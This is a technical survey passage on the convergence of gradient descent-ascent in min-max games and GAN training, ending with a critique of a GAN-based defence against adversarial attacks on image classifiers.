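Random restarts can take a very long time to land near a solution. Suppose that x, y and v have ten entries in total, and that the method reaches a solution only from starting points within 0.1 of it. The probability that a random restart lands close enough is then at most about 1 in 38 trillion, and it falls rapidly as the number of variables grows. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave bounds on the running time to future work.

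Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, had earlier obtained a global guarantee of a different kind. Their method, STON'R, works on a box and always starts from the same corner. A coordinate is satisfied if the player who controls it cannot gain, to first order, by changing it. STON'R satisfies the coordinates one at a time:

1. It moves the first coordinate until that coordinate is satisfied.
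2. It then moves the next one, adjusting the earlier coordinates so that they stay satisfied.
3. If it reaches a wall of the box first, it holds a coordinate at the wall or goes back to an earlier one.

The number of satisfied coordinates can fall along the way, so the proof uses the idea behind PPAD rather than relying on steady progress. The points where STON'R changes direction form a finite network in which each point has at most one successor and one predecessor. The starting corner has no predecessor, so the path cannot loop and must end, which it can do only at a stationary point.

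The theorem assumes that certain blocks of second derivatives stay invertible and that some coincidences do not occur at the boundary. It guarantees that the method stops in finite time, but not in time polynomial in the number of variables. Each step requires second derivatives. The paper calls its target a local min-max equilibrium, but the neighbourhood in its definition is so small that any stationary point qualifies, including one that is a minimum in the max-player's variables.

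*A Convergent and Dimension-Independent Min-Max Optimization Algorithm* (2020) also proves convergence from any starting point, using only first-order information, but again to a type of equilibrium defined in the paper itself.

### Faster rates under extra structure

Polynomial rates are possible under assumptions about how f depends on y. The table gives the number of gradients needed to reach accuracy ε, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where κ is the condition number and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise.

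| Assumption on f in y | Method | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | GDA | κ²/ε² |
| Concave | GDA | 1/ε⁶ |
| Concave | Best known methods | 1/ε³ |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Stochastic GDA | κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴ |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Smoothed alternating GDA | κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴ |
| f_yy invertible wherever ∇_y f = 0 | Penalty method | 1/ε² |

All rows of the table except the last concern stationary points of Φ, which need not be local minimax points. GDA's bound is much larger when the payoff is concave but not strongly concave. At ε = 0.01, it is of order 10¹², compared with 10⁶ for the best methods.

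The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition allows flat directions in y, but it requires every stationary point in y to be a global maximum for that x. In October 2026, Ha proved in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* that the rate in the table is the best stochastic GDA can achieve with a fixed timescale ratio γ and step sizes that never increase. The ratio must be of order κ², since GDA with a ratio of smaller order can fail to find a stationary point even without noise. Li and colleagues' threshold of κ is lower because it applies only near a solution. Smoothed alternating GDA, which adds a slow auxiliary variable on the min-player's side, has a noise term smaller by a factor of κ², or 10,000 when κ is 100.

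The penalty method in the last row comes from Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, published in September. It allows several local maxima in y, and even minima and saddle points. Dong and colleagues measure how much the max-player could gain by moving from y, after a charge for distance:

G(x, y) = max over v of [f(x, v) − (p/2)|v − y|²] − f(x, y)

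For p above L, G is zero exactly when ∇_y f is zero. The method runs gradient descent in both x and y on f + ρG, where ρ is a large constant. This single function falls at every step, so the players cannot cycle.

The result also requires the points where f + ρG is low to form a bounded region, and the constants hidden in 1/ε² may be very large for a hard game. The method may stop at a minimum or saddle point in y instead of a maximum, because G vanishes at all three. In the paper's tests, the point it finds is a saddle point for the max-player.

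### Tests on neural networks

Extragradient is commonly used on large problems, but the methods with stronger guarantees have mostly been run on very small ones. Dong and colleagues used quadratic functions with 3 and 30 variables, and the STON'R paper compares methods on functions of two variables. On one of these two-variable functions, follow-the-ridge ended at corners that were not solutions unless it started close to the solution.

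Hu and Simchi-Levi tested functions of two to four variables. In two of the tests, all runs began very close to a stationary point that is not local minimax. Their method left it and approached a true solution, while two-timescale extragradient and its double-step successor did not. Without the comparison step, their method also went to the wrong point. These tests used fixed parameters and no restarts, so they are evidence for the comparison step but not for the search procedure behind the global theorem.

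Wang and colleagues trained small GANs. On one-dimensional data with three clusters, follow-the-ridge reproduced all three, while GDA missed some. They also trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on the zeros and ones of MNIST. Over 100,000 iterations, the gradients fell much faster than under GDA, though not to zero. The better convergence did not produce better digits.

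## Evidence from small and full-size GANs

When each network in a GAN has a single parameter, training circles the solution forever, but small changes to the discriminator's objective can make it converge. Nobody can solve the equations of a full-size GAN as they can for this small one, but researchers have computed eigenvalues near its final weights and tested whether one network could still improve its objective while the other stayed fixed.

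### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to two numbers. All the real data sit at one point, 0. The generator always outputs the number x, so it matches the data when x = 0. The discriminator gives a point u the score yu, and a high score means that the point is probably generated. With ℓ(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), the textbook GAN payoff becomes

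f(x, y) = ℓ(xy) + ℓ(0)

They called this game the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

The gradient is yℓ′(xy) in x and xℓ′(xy) in y. Since ℓ′ is positive everywhere, both are zero only at the origin. There f_xx = f_yy = 0 and f_xy = ℓ′(0) = ½, so at γ = 1

J = [ 0, −½ ; ½, 0 ]

and the eigenvalues are i/2 and −i/2. Real parts of zero leave the eigenvalue test undecided, but the motion is simple enough to work out directly. In continuous time, ½(x² + y²) changes at the rate −xyℓ′(xy) + xyℓ′(xy), which is zero, so the players circle the origin at a constant distance. GDA with finite steps drifts outwards, as it does on xy. At η = 0.1, one lap near the origin takes about 126 steps and leaves the players about 17% further away.

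Suppose the generator starts at x = 1 and the discriminator at y = 0. The discriminator raises its slope y to separate the generated point from the real one, and this slope pushes the generator towards 0. When the generator reaches 0, the slope is at its steepest, so it pushes the generator past 0. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens in the opposite direction.

At x = 0 the discriminator's gradient is zero whatever its slope y, so the gradient does not push the slope towards zero. A generator that starts exactly on the data therefore moves off it unless y is also zero. A large timescale ratio γ does not help, because f_xx and f_yy are both zero, so the trace of J is zero at every γ. In simulations by Mescheder and colleagues, updating the players in turn gives a stable cycle.

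### What a gradient penalty changes

The discriminator needs a reason to flatten its score once the generator has matched the data. A zero-centred gradient penalty supplies one by charging the discriminator for the squared gradient of its score with respect to the image. In the Dirac-GAN this gradient is y everywhere, so a penalty of weight c subtracts (c/2)y² from the discriminator's payoff. The lower right entry of J changes from 0 to −c, and the eigenvalues become

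λ = −c/2 ± √(c²/4 − ¼)

Both eigenvalues have a negative real part for every positive c, so GDA converges if it starts nearby and takes small enough steps. The penalty has turned a degenerate point into a strict local minimax point, because f_yy is now −c and the Schur complement is 1/(4c).

The weight still affects how the players approach the origin. At c = 0.1 the eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.5i, and the players spiral in slowly. At c = 1 both equal −½ and the rotation disappears. At c = 4 they are about −0.06 and −3.9, and the discriminator flattens so quickly that the generator gets hardly any signal and moves slowly towards the data.

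For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions: R₁, which averages the squared gradient over real images, and R₂, which averages it over generated ones. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, gives the same reason for R₁. Once the generated images are realistic, the generator's updates should stop, and the easiest way to do this is to make the discriminator flat at real images. FGSM and PGD also follow a gradient with respect to the image, but the score that R₁ flattens measures whether an image is real, not what it shows.

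Several popular variants fail on the Dirac-GAN. The table gives the results of Mescheder and colleagues for data with a probability density over the whole space and for data that may lie on a thinner set, such as a point or a curved surface.

| Training method | What it changes | Converges locally with a density | Converges locally on thinner sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook GAN | – | Yes | Not always |
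| Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) | Uses raw scores and limits the discriminator's slope | Not always | Not always |
| WGAN-GP | Penalises slopes that differ from 1 | Not always | Not always |
| DRAGAN | Also uses a penalty that is not centred on zero | Yes | Not always |
| Instance noise | Adds random noise to real and generated images | Yes | Yes |
| R₁ or R₂ | Penalises any slope, on real or on generated images | Yes | Yes |

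In a Wasserstein GAN, ℓ(t) is t, and the discriminator's slope must stay within a limit, say between −1 and 1. Its best slope is then 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. A discriminator that takes a fixed number of steps per generator step cannot switch between these slopes in time when x changes sign. Training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step would restore convergence, but few people do that. WGAN-GP has a different fault, since it rewards a slope of 1 even when the generator has already matched the data.

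These are failures to converge exactly, and Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice. They also found that the Dirac-GAN converges in continuous time, though extremely slowly, with the common non-saturating objective, in which the generator maximises log D(G(z)).

### The assumption that separates two proofs

A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) had proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* that the textbook GAN does converge, at an exponential rate and without any penalty term, when training starts near an equilibrium. They too worked with simultaneous gradient steps. They also showed that the game is not convex-concave even when both networks are linear, because the payoff can be concave in the generator's weights as well as the discriminator's.

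At the solution Nagarajan and Kolter consider, the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every image a score of 0, so f_xx is zero, as in the Dirac-GAN. Stability therefore has to come from f_yy, which measures how much the discriminator's objective falls when its scores move away from 0. When ℓ curves downwards, any such move on real images lowers the objective. In a Wasserstein GAN, ℓ is a straight line, so f_yy is zero, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that training can then cycle.

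Their proof assumes that, near the solution, the generator's outputs cover the same points as the real data. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because its real data cover only the point 0, while a generator at x = 0.1 covers only the point 0.1. The two sets coincide only at the solution itself. The real data also can't determine the discriminator's slope, because every slope gives the point 0 a score of 0.

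Instance noise shows the effect of spreading out the data. If noise with standard deviation σ is added to both the real and the generated point, a sloping discriminator misjudges real points on one side of 0 and generated points on the other. This makes f_yy = −σ²/2, and the eigenvalues are −σ²/4 ± √(σ⁴/16 − ¼). Any noise therefore makes the origin stable, but when σ is small, the real part of the eigenvalues is tiny. As long as the eigenvalues are complex, GDA converges only if the step size η is below 2σ², which is 0.0002 for σ = 0.01.

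Natural images are closer to the thin case. Almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all arrangements, probably close to a surface of much lower dimension. A discriminator can slope steeply in directions off this surface without misclassifying any real image. Mescheder and colleagues argue that this makes the Dirac-GAN a prototype for image GANs, and that even a density concentrated near such a surface would produce eigenvalues very close to the imaginary axis.

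They then proved that GANs with R₁ or R₂ converge locally even when the data and the generated images lie on thin sets. Unlike the theorems on strict solutions, their proof allows for networks with many equivalent settings of the weights, and it shows convergence to the set of equivalent solutions instead of to one point. It requires a discriminator that can detect any small departure of the generator from the data.

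Training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse on two demanding tasks: generating photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and generating celebrity faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. With the R₁ penalty, training was stable on both. On four two-dimensional data sets, where the distance to the true distribution could be estimated, the penalties did only slightly better than no penalty.

### Two slightly larger models

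The Dirac-GAN has one real point and one generated point, so it cannot show how a generator divides its output among several kinds of image. Becker, Pandit and colleagues solved a model with many real and generated points in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. The generator moves its points directly, and the discriminator is a sum of smooth bumps of fixed width, a standard approximation to a very wide network. A penalty limits the discriminator's overall size.

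The exact eigenvalues depend on whether the generated points near a real point carry more or less probability than the real point. If they carry less, the real point attracts them when the steps are small enough. If several generated points together carry more, the arrangement is unstable and some of them leave. GDA can therefore correct a surplus of one kind of image, at least locally. The generated points often oscillate as they converge. For example, two eigenvalues are −0.58 ± 0.68i when one generated point has 80% of a real point's probability and the bump width, the penalty weight and γ all equal 1.

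Grimmer and colleagues trained a GAN nearly as simple as these on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Each network had 3,072 parameters, one for each colour value of a 32 × 32 image. The generator added a fixed image to random noise, and the discriminator applied a logistic function to a weighted sum of the pixels. All runs started near the solution, with a step size of 0.2 and batches of ten samples. GDA spiralled outwards, alternating GDA settled into a stable cycle, and extragradient converged. The difference comes from the finite step size, since all three methods have the same continuous-time limit.

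They then added a squared penalty on each network's weights. As its coefficient increased, GDA stopped diverging and instead circled in a stable loop, which shrank to a point at a coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6. The generator can only shift noise and cannot produce pictures, so this is evidence about the dynamics of GANs on real data but not about useful GANs.

### GANs without Nash equilibria

The convergence proofs for R₁ and R₂ assume that the generator can match the data exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) point out in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that a generator that reproduced the training set would merely have memorised it, and that the usual limits on generators prevent this. They prove that without an exact match, a GAN may have no Nash equilibrium.

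In their example, the data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation above 1. The generator applies a linear map to standard normal noise and may shift the result, but may not stretch the noise in any direction. Its output is therefore always too narrow. They show that the textbook GAN has no Nash equilibrium if the discriminator may be any function. A Wasserstein GAN in one dimension has none either. A version with squared distances and a quadratic discriminator does not even have a local Nash point.

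A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose that the data have a standard deviation of 2 and the generator produces a standard normal distribution, the closest fit it can achieve. Real points far from the centre are then more common than generated ones, and the best discriminator gives a point at 0 a probability of about 0.33 of being real, compared with 0.69 at 2 and 0.94 at 3. Against this fixed discriminator, the generator gains by shifting all its output to one side, where these probabilities are higher. This gain would not last, because a discriminator that adjusted would soon detect the shift. The generator's best choice when it moves first is thus not a best reply to the discriminator it meets.

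The result depends on whether the generator's output is too narrow or too wide. If it is always too wide, the two Wasserstein versions do have Nash equilibria.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested three kinds of trained GAN: a Wasserstein GAN that clips the discriminator's weights, WGAN-GP, and a standard GAN with spectral normalisation, which limits how steep each layer of the discriminator can be. They trained each on MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using a four-layer convolutional design called DCGAN for both the generator and the discriminator. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000.

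If training had reached a local Nash point, the generator could not have lowered the payoff by small steps. In all six experiments, the payoff fell quickly from the start and the images lost all their quality. This rules out a local Nash point, but the payoff would also fall if training had never reached a stationary point.

Their alternative is the proximal equilibrium, where the discriminator may adjust but pays a charge for moving. The payoff becomes

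f_prox(x, y) = max over y′ of [ f(x, y′) − (κ/2) · distance(y′, y)² ]

where the distance compares how the two discriminators' scores slope at real images. (Here κ is the weight of the charge, not a condition number.) A Nash equilibrium of this new payoff is a proximal equilibrium of the original game. At κ = 0 the discriminator adjusts freely and the definition gives global minimax points. As κ grows without bound, it gives ordinary Nash equilibria. Every proximal equilibrium is a global minimax point, unlike the local minimax points of Jin and colleagues.

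They repeated the test with κ = 0.1, giving the discriminator 50 steps to adjust before each generator update. The payoff and image quality hardly changed, so the trained generators were close to a local optimum against a discriminator that adjusts, though not against a frozen one. Training on the proximal payoff also raised the Inception score, a classifier-based measure of image clarity and variety, in all four comparisons on CIFAR-10. For the spectrally normalised GANs, it rose from 5.12 to 5.72 and from 5.62 to 6.12. But proximal training used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, against five in ordinary training, and the extra computation may explain part of the gain.

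### Eigenvalues of trained networks

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked directly at the weights where training ended. They used three data sets:

- a mixture of two one-dimensional normal distributions, with 10,000 samples and networks of one hidden layer of 100 units;
- MNIST, with the DCGAN design and spectral normalisation in the discriminator;
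- CIFAR-10, with a ResNet, a deep network whose layers have shortcut connections.

They trained a GAN with the non-saturating objective and a WGAN-GP on each dataset. The main results come from extragradient, combined with Adam's step-size rule for the two image sets. On the mixture, plain gradient steps were unstable and the gradients never became small.

Their first measurement needs only gradients. They drew a straight line from the initial weights to the best weights found in training, extended it slightly past them, and computed the cosine of the angle between the line and the players' gradients at points along it. If the best weights only attract the players, the cosine changes sign abruptly there. If the players only rotate around them, the cosine stays near zero except for a bump close to the best weights. Every GAN they trained produced a bump, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the cosine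 also changed sign, so these GANs both rotated around the best weights and moved towards them.

The second measurement was of the largest-magnitude eigenvalues of J, computed from products of J with vectors. Many had large imaginary parts, as in the Dirac-GAN. The eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis with the non-saturating objective and spread further into the stable side with WGAN-GP. This fits WGAN-GP's somewhat better results in these experiments, though the ranking on the Dirac-GAN was the reverse.

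In most cases, all the computed eigenvalues were on the stable side and the gradients were small, so Berard and colleagues concluded that training had reached a stable point. This evidence is incomplete because they computed only the largest eigenvalues and would have missed a small one on the unstable side. Some runs ended at weights with clearly unstable eigenvalues and still produced images of similar quality.

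The result on Nash points is firmer, since a single eigenvalue of the wrong sign rules one out. The largest eigenvalues of each network's own second-derivative matrix, computed with the other network held fixed, showed that the generator was always at a saddle point, where its loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and never at a minimum. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating objective, the discriminator was at a saddle point too.

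The generator can be at a saddle point at a local minimax point, because f may curve downwards in x if the discriminator's response compensates. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball kept on a saddle by the saddle's fast rotation. Whether their GANs had reached local minimax points depends on the Schur complement, which they did not compute. The discriminator cannot be at a saddle point at any local solution, because every definition requires the second player to be at a local optimum. The CIFAR-10 GAN therefore does not meet even the definition of a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, which covers games that are not zero-sum.

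The step sizes also differed from those recommended in the theory of large γ. On MNIST with the non-saturating objective, the generator's nominal step size was four times the discriminator's, so γ was ¼.

The discriminator's saddle point on CIFAR-10 is evidence against Lindqvist and Izmailov's assumption that GAN training ends at a minimax solution.

### What non-convergence costs in practice

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists three forms of instability in GANs: divergence, mode collapse, and oscillation around the solution. Divergence ruins a training run. Oscillation does less damage, but the generated images depend on when training stops, and another thousand updates may make the generator worse.

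The payoff is a poor guide to when to stop training. In the Dirac-GAN, it equals −log 4 at the solution, but also whenever either x or y is zero, which happens four times each time the players circle the solution. The payoff alone therefore can't show whether they have reached it. For this reason, people who train GANs generate thousands of images at regular intervals, score them, and keep the version of the generator that scores best.

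They also average the weights. Each update moves a second copy of the generator a small fraction of the way towards the current one, and this second copy is the one kept after training. According to *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026), averaging became standard after the developers of an influential face generator found that fluctuating weights caused visible flaws. If the players circle a solution, the average lies closer to it than the current weights do. But the average doesn't affect training, so the players keep circling.

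A GAN can produce good images without reaching a Nash point, because users keep the generator and discard the discriminator. Image quality depends only on how closely the generated images match the data. A Nash point also requires that the generator be unable to exploit the current discriminator, and every imperfect discriminator has weaknesses. In the frozen-discriminator tests, the generator exploited those weaknesses and its images got worse. During normal training, the discriminator corrects its weaknesses as they appear, which keeps the images realistic.

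Mode collapse needs a separate explanation, since training can be stable and still miss some kinds of image. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, attribute it to the textbook objective. The discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, and a single boundary may be enough. The generator can then succeed by moving all its images just across that boundary, even if they end up near only a few real ones.

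### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues built a GAN called R3GAN around a relativistic objective, which judges each generated image against a real one. If D(u) is a score that is high for generated images, as in the Dirac-GAN, the payoff is

E[ ℓ(D(G(z)) − D(u)) ]

where E averages over random inputs z and real images u. A generated image now has to look as real as the particular image it is paired with, so crossing one common boundary is not enough. Earlier work had shown that, under reasonable assumptions, this objective has no local minima that correspond to missing modes.

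On the Dirac-GAN, the real point has a score of 0, so the relativistic payoff is ℓ(xy). This differs from the textbook payoff only by a constant, so the players circle as before. Huang and colleagues prove that the unpenalised version does not always converge, and that adding R₁ or R₂ makes it converge locally, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

They tested the objective on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three digits and so have 1,000 possible kinds. With small ResNets, the results were:

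| Objective | Kinds of image produced, out of 1,000 | Divergence from a uniform mix |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, with R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Textbook, with R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, with R₁ only | Training diverged | – |
| Textbook, with R₁ only | Training diverged | – |

The textbook GAN with both penalties was stable and still missed 307 kinds of image, so stability alone did not prevent mode collapse.

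A local convergence theorem may guarantee little about a full training run. R₁ alone is enough for local convergence, but the runs that used only R₁ diverged early, and varying its weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Huang and colleagues explain that training starts far from the solution, where generated images look nothing like real ones. A penalty on real images then hardly restrains the discriminator on generated images, so its gradients there explode.

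A stable objective let them remove many special techniques from StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, and replace its network design with a newer one. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained classifier computes from real and generated images. Lower scores are better. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 in a short training run. Without its special techniques it scored 12.46. The new objective lowered this to 11.65, and adding the new networks lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement therefore came from the networks, and the case for the objective is that it made training stable enough to change them.

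After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It scored 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. A diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many steps, scored 2.23 on the same ImageNet task and needed 79 network evaluations per image, while R3GAN needs one. Some GANs score lower than R3GAN, but their discriminators use a classifier trained on ImageNet, which can improve FID without making the images look better. Huang and colleagues had not tried R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text. Neither a low FID nor steady training shows that the weights have reached a local solution.

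### Damping methods of 2026

Nowinowski and Krawiec use the averaged generator in training. The current and averaged generators receive the same random input, and the current one is penalized if their images differ. In the Dirac-GAN, if a is the slow average of x, the penalty is (α/2)(x − a)². Because a lags behind x, the penalty opposes x's motion, like friction. In continuous time, the eigenvalues are the roots of a cubic equation, and all three have negative real parts for every positive α, whatever the players' step sizes.

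The benefit varied on full-size networks. For ProjectedGAN, which uses a pretrained network in its discriminator, the FID on faces fell from 3.90 to 3.15, and a stronger penalty with a slower average brought it to 2.74. The method matched the original's final score with about a third of the training images. For StyleNAT, a transformer-based GAN, the FID rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.27. The penalty also makes each update considerably slower, so Nowinowski and Krawiec suggest using it to improve GANs that have already been trained.

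In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (October 2026) use a method from control theory. They treat training as the motion of a physical object, add friction to each player's velocity, and couple the two players' velocities. They prove that the velocities decay exponentially to zero if the friction coefficient is more than twice a bound on the second derivatives of f.

The theorem shows that the players stop, but not that they stop at a solution. Integrating the equations of motion over time turns the friction term into a spring-like force that pulls each player back to where it started. The players stop where the added forces balance the gradients, so the gradients there need not be zero.

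The algorithm that Luo and colleagues run also differs from the theorem's system in using current gradients instead of velocities. With friction coefficient r and coupling β, each player takes its usual step multiplied by 1 − r, plus β times a step along the other player's gradient. On the payoff kxy, the eigenvalues for small steps are βk ± i(1 − r)k. Friction therefore only slows the circling, and the players spiral inwards only if β and k have opposite signs. But the sign of k depends on whether a high discriminator score means "real" or "generated", which makes no difference to the GAN. In the Dirac-GAN, where the second derivatives are at most ½ at the solution, the theorem requires r above 1, which would reverse each player's own step.

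The measured results are nevertheless good. With r between 0.001 and 0.1, Luo and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller data sets, for seven days:

| Data | FID without control | Best FID with control | Oscillation on the last day, without and with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3.37 | 2.91 | 0.24 and 0.02 |
| LSUN Cat, 256 × 256 | 10.48 | 8.18 | 0.44 and 0.16 |
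| FFHQ, 1024 × 1024 | 7.81 | 5.46 | 0.39 and 0.16 |

Luo and colleagues tried nine settings on each of three data sets, and 25 of the 27 combinations beat the uncontrolled version, so the improvement does not depend on one lucky choice of setting. The theorem does not explain the improvement because it covers only continuous motion, and they leave the stability of the discrete updates to future work.

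## A classifier trained as a GAN discriminator

Users of a GAN normally keep the generator and discard the discriminator. The Minimax Defense keeps both networks and uses the discriminator to classify images. Lindqvist and Izmailov reported that the defense was nearly as accurate on most attacked digits and traffic signs as an undefended classifier is on clean ones. They credited minimax training, which they believed leads to weights that gradient descent cannot reach, and the generator, which redraws each image before the discriminator classifies it.

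### How the Minimax Defense works

The generator is an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a set of internal values and builds a new image from them. Its input is an image u from the data set instead of random numbers, so G(u) is a redrawn version of u.

The discriminator is an image classifier with two labels for every class. With K classes it has 2K labels, which on MNIST run from Real-0 and Fake-0 to Real-9 and Fake-9. During training, the discriminator learns to label a handwritten 3 from the data set Real-3 and the generator's version of it Fake-3. The system classifies a new image in three steps:

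1. The generator redraws the image.
2. The discriminator gives each of the 2K labels a probability.
3. The system adds the two probabilities for each class and chooses the class with the largest sum.

If Real-3 and Fake-3 each get 0.3 and Real-8 gets 0.4, the answer is 3, although Real-8 is the most probable single label.

For MNIST, the payoff that Lindqvist and Izmailov print is

Σ E[log D(u)] + Σ E[1 − log D(G(u))]

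where the first sum runs over the ten real labels and the second over the ten fake ones. The second term differs from the textbook log(1 − D(G(z))), which can never exceed zero. Here the discriminator could raise the payoff without limit by letting D(G(u)) approach zero, so it would have no best reply. The formula may be a misprint. In an earlier version of the design, Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov (2018), in *AutoGAN*, trained the discriminator with categorical cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct label.

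Both networks learned by gradient steps. The discriminator used Adadelta on MNIST, RMSprop on CIFAR-10 and plain stochastic gradient descent on traffic signs. Adadelta and RMSprop rescale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The generator used Adadelta throughout, and the combined model of both networks used stochastic gradient descent. Training lasted 10 passes through the data on MNIST and traffic signs and 64 on CIFAR-10. Some runs also used adversarial training on images altered by the same kind of attack used in the test, and these images were replaced with a new set after every 60 batches.

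### Accuracy under attack

The undefended classifier in these tests has the same layers as the discriminator, but only K labels and no generator in front of it. Each arrow in the table points from the undefended classifier's accuracy to that of the Minimax Defense. The Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence setting controls how far the wrong label's score must lead before the attack counts as successful.

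| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean images | 98.93% | 83.14% | 96.97% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 81.18% → 97.01% | 10.28% → 76.79% | 28.74% → 81.41% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2), confidence 0 | 0.84% → 98.07% | 8.73% → 73.90% | 1.41% → 93.66% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2), confidence 40 | 0.79% → 97.50% | 8.82% → 69.73% | 1.56% → 94.54% |
| DeepFool | 1.12% → 98.87% | 8.99% → 76.61% | 1.43% → 94.57% |
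| Adversarial training as well | No run marked | Some runs | Some runs |

The traffic signs come from a German collection with 43 classes, so the discriminator should have 86 labels. The published list of layers gives it 20, probably by mistake.

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the attack it will face, so the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign results do not isolate the effect of the GAN. The MNIST results are better evidence, but the ranking of the attacks changes oddly under the defence. FGSM was by far the weakest attack against the undefended digit classifier, leaving 81% of digits correctly classified, while the others left about 1%. Against the Minimax Defense, FGSM did more damage than either DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner at confidence 0. The same reversal occurs on traffic signs.

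Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool also have no limit on the size of the perturbation, although Carlini–Wagner must keep each pixel within its valid range. Without a limit, an attacker can always succeed against a classifier that works at all, for example by replacing an image of a 3 with an 8 from the test set. Researchers therefore usually judge a defence against these attacks by how large a perturbation they need. An accuracy of 98% means that in 98% of cases the search ended at an image the full system still classified correctly. Either the gradients led the search in the wrong direction, or the search used a different function from the one that classified the images.

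The FGSM results on MNIST are also inconsistent. At ε = 0.1, accuracy is 97.01% in the main results but 98.52% in a comparison with another defence, and Lindqvist and Izmailov do not explain the difference. The comparison also gives exactly 98.52% at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, and then 86.72% at ε = 0.3. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so identical percentages mean that the classifier got the same number right while the budget grew twentyfold. A working attack would normally lower accuracy at least slightly with a larger budget.

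### The argument from minimax training

Lindqvist and Izmailov's argument can be written as four claims:

1. All the leading attacks use gradients.
2. Ordinary classifiers learn by gradient descent, but a GAN discriminator does not.
3. Minimax training ends at weights that gradient descent cannot reach.
4. Gradient-based attacks therefore fail against a classifier with such weights.

The best-known attacks use the classifier's gradients, but the Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks need only its predicted label. Even if the rest of the argument held, the defence would not protect against them.

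The discriminator learns by gradient descent, since all three of its optimisers are gradient methods. While the generator is fixed, each discriminator update is an ordinary training step for a classifier with 2K labels. Unlike in ordinary training, half of the images come from a generator that keeps changing.

To support the claim about unreachable weights, Lindqvist and Izmailov cite Daskalakis and Panageas, who they say showed that gradient methods fail to converge to local minimax solutions. But the theorem does not show that these solutions are unreachable, and it concerns GDA, the kind of method used to train the GAN itself. If GDA could not reach the solutions, neither could the Minimax Defense.

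Ordinary gradient descent could also reach the discriminator's final weights, because at a strict local solution they are a strict local maximum of the discriminator's objective. If someone froze the generator and moved these weights slightly, training the discriminator alone would return them to the same values.

There is also no evidence that these GANs reached a solution. Lindqvist and Izmailov report no gradient sizes or eigenvalues at the end of training. Ten passes through MNIST in batches of 32 is about 19,000 batches, which may or may not be enough. One CIFAR-10 GAN that Berard and colleagues examined had not reached a solution.

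### Why the training method does not stop an attack

The last claim would fail even if the others were true. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image by following the gradient of the loss with respect to it. That gradient depends only on the image and the final weights, not on the path training took to reach them.

The linear classifier that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used to explain adversarial examples makes this concrete. If its 784 weights all have size 0.05, an FGSM step with a budget of ε = 0.1 lowers the score by

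784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92

If a positive score means "3" and a negative score means "8", an image with a score of 2 drops to −1.92. When a logistic function converts scores to probabilities, the probability of a 3 falls from 0.88 to 0.13. The same weights give the same result whether they came from gradient descent, came from a minimax game or were set by hand.

A GAN discriminator in fact needs a usable gradient with respect to the image, because the generator learns from it. By the chain rule, the gradient of D(G(z)) with respect to the generator's weights x is

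(∂G/∂x)ᵀ ∇_u D

where the second factor is the discriminator's gradient at the generated image. If that factor were zero everywhere, the generator would stop learning. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, describe the generator as taking the attacker's place in GAN training.

At the ideal solution of a GAN, the discriminator cannot distinguish real images from generated ones, so the gradient of its real-versus-generated score vanishes. But the discriminator in the Minimax Defense must also distinguish a 3 from an 8. Its score for "3" must fall somewhere along any path of images from a 3 to an 8, so the gradient of that score cannot be zero everywhere.

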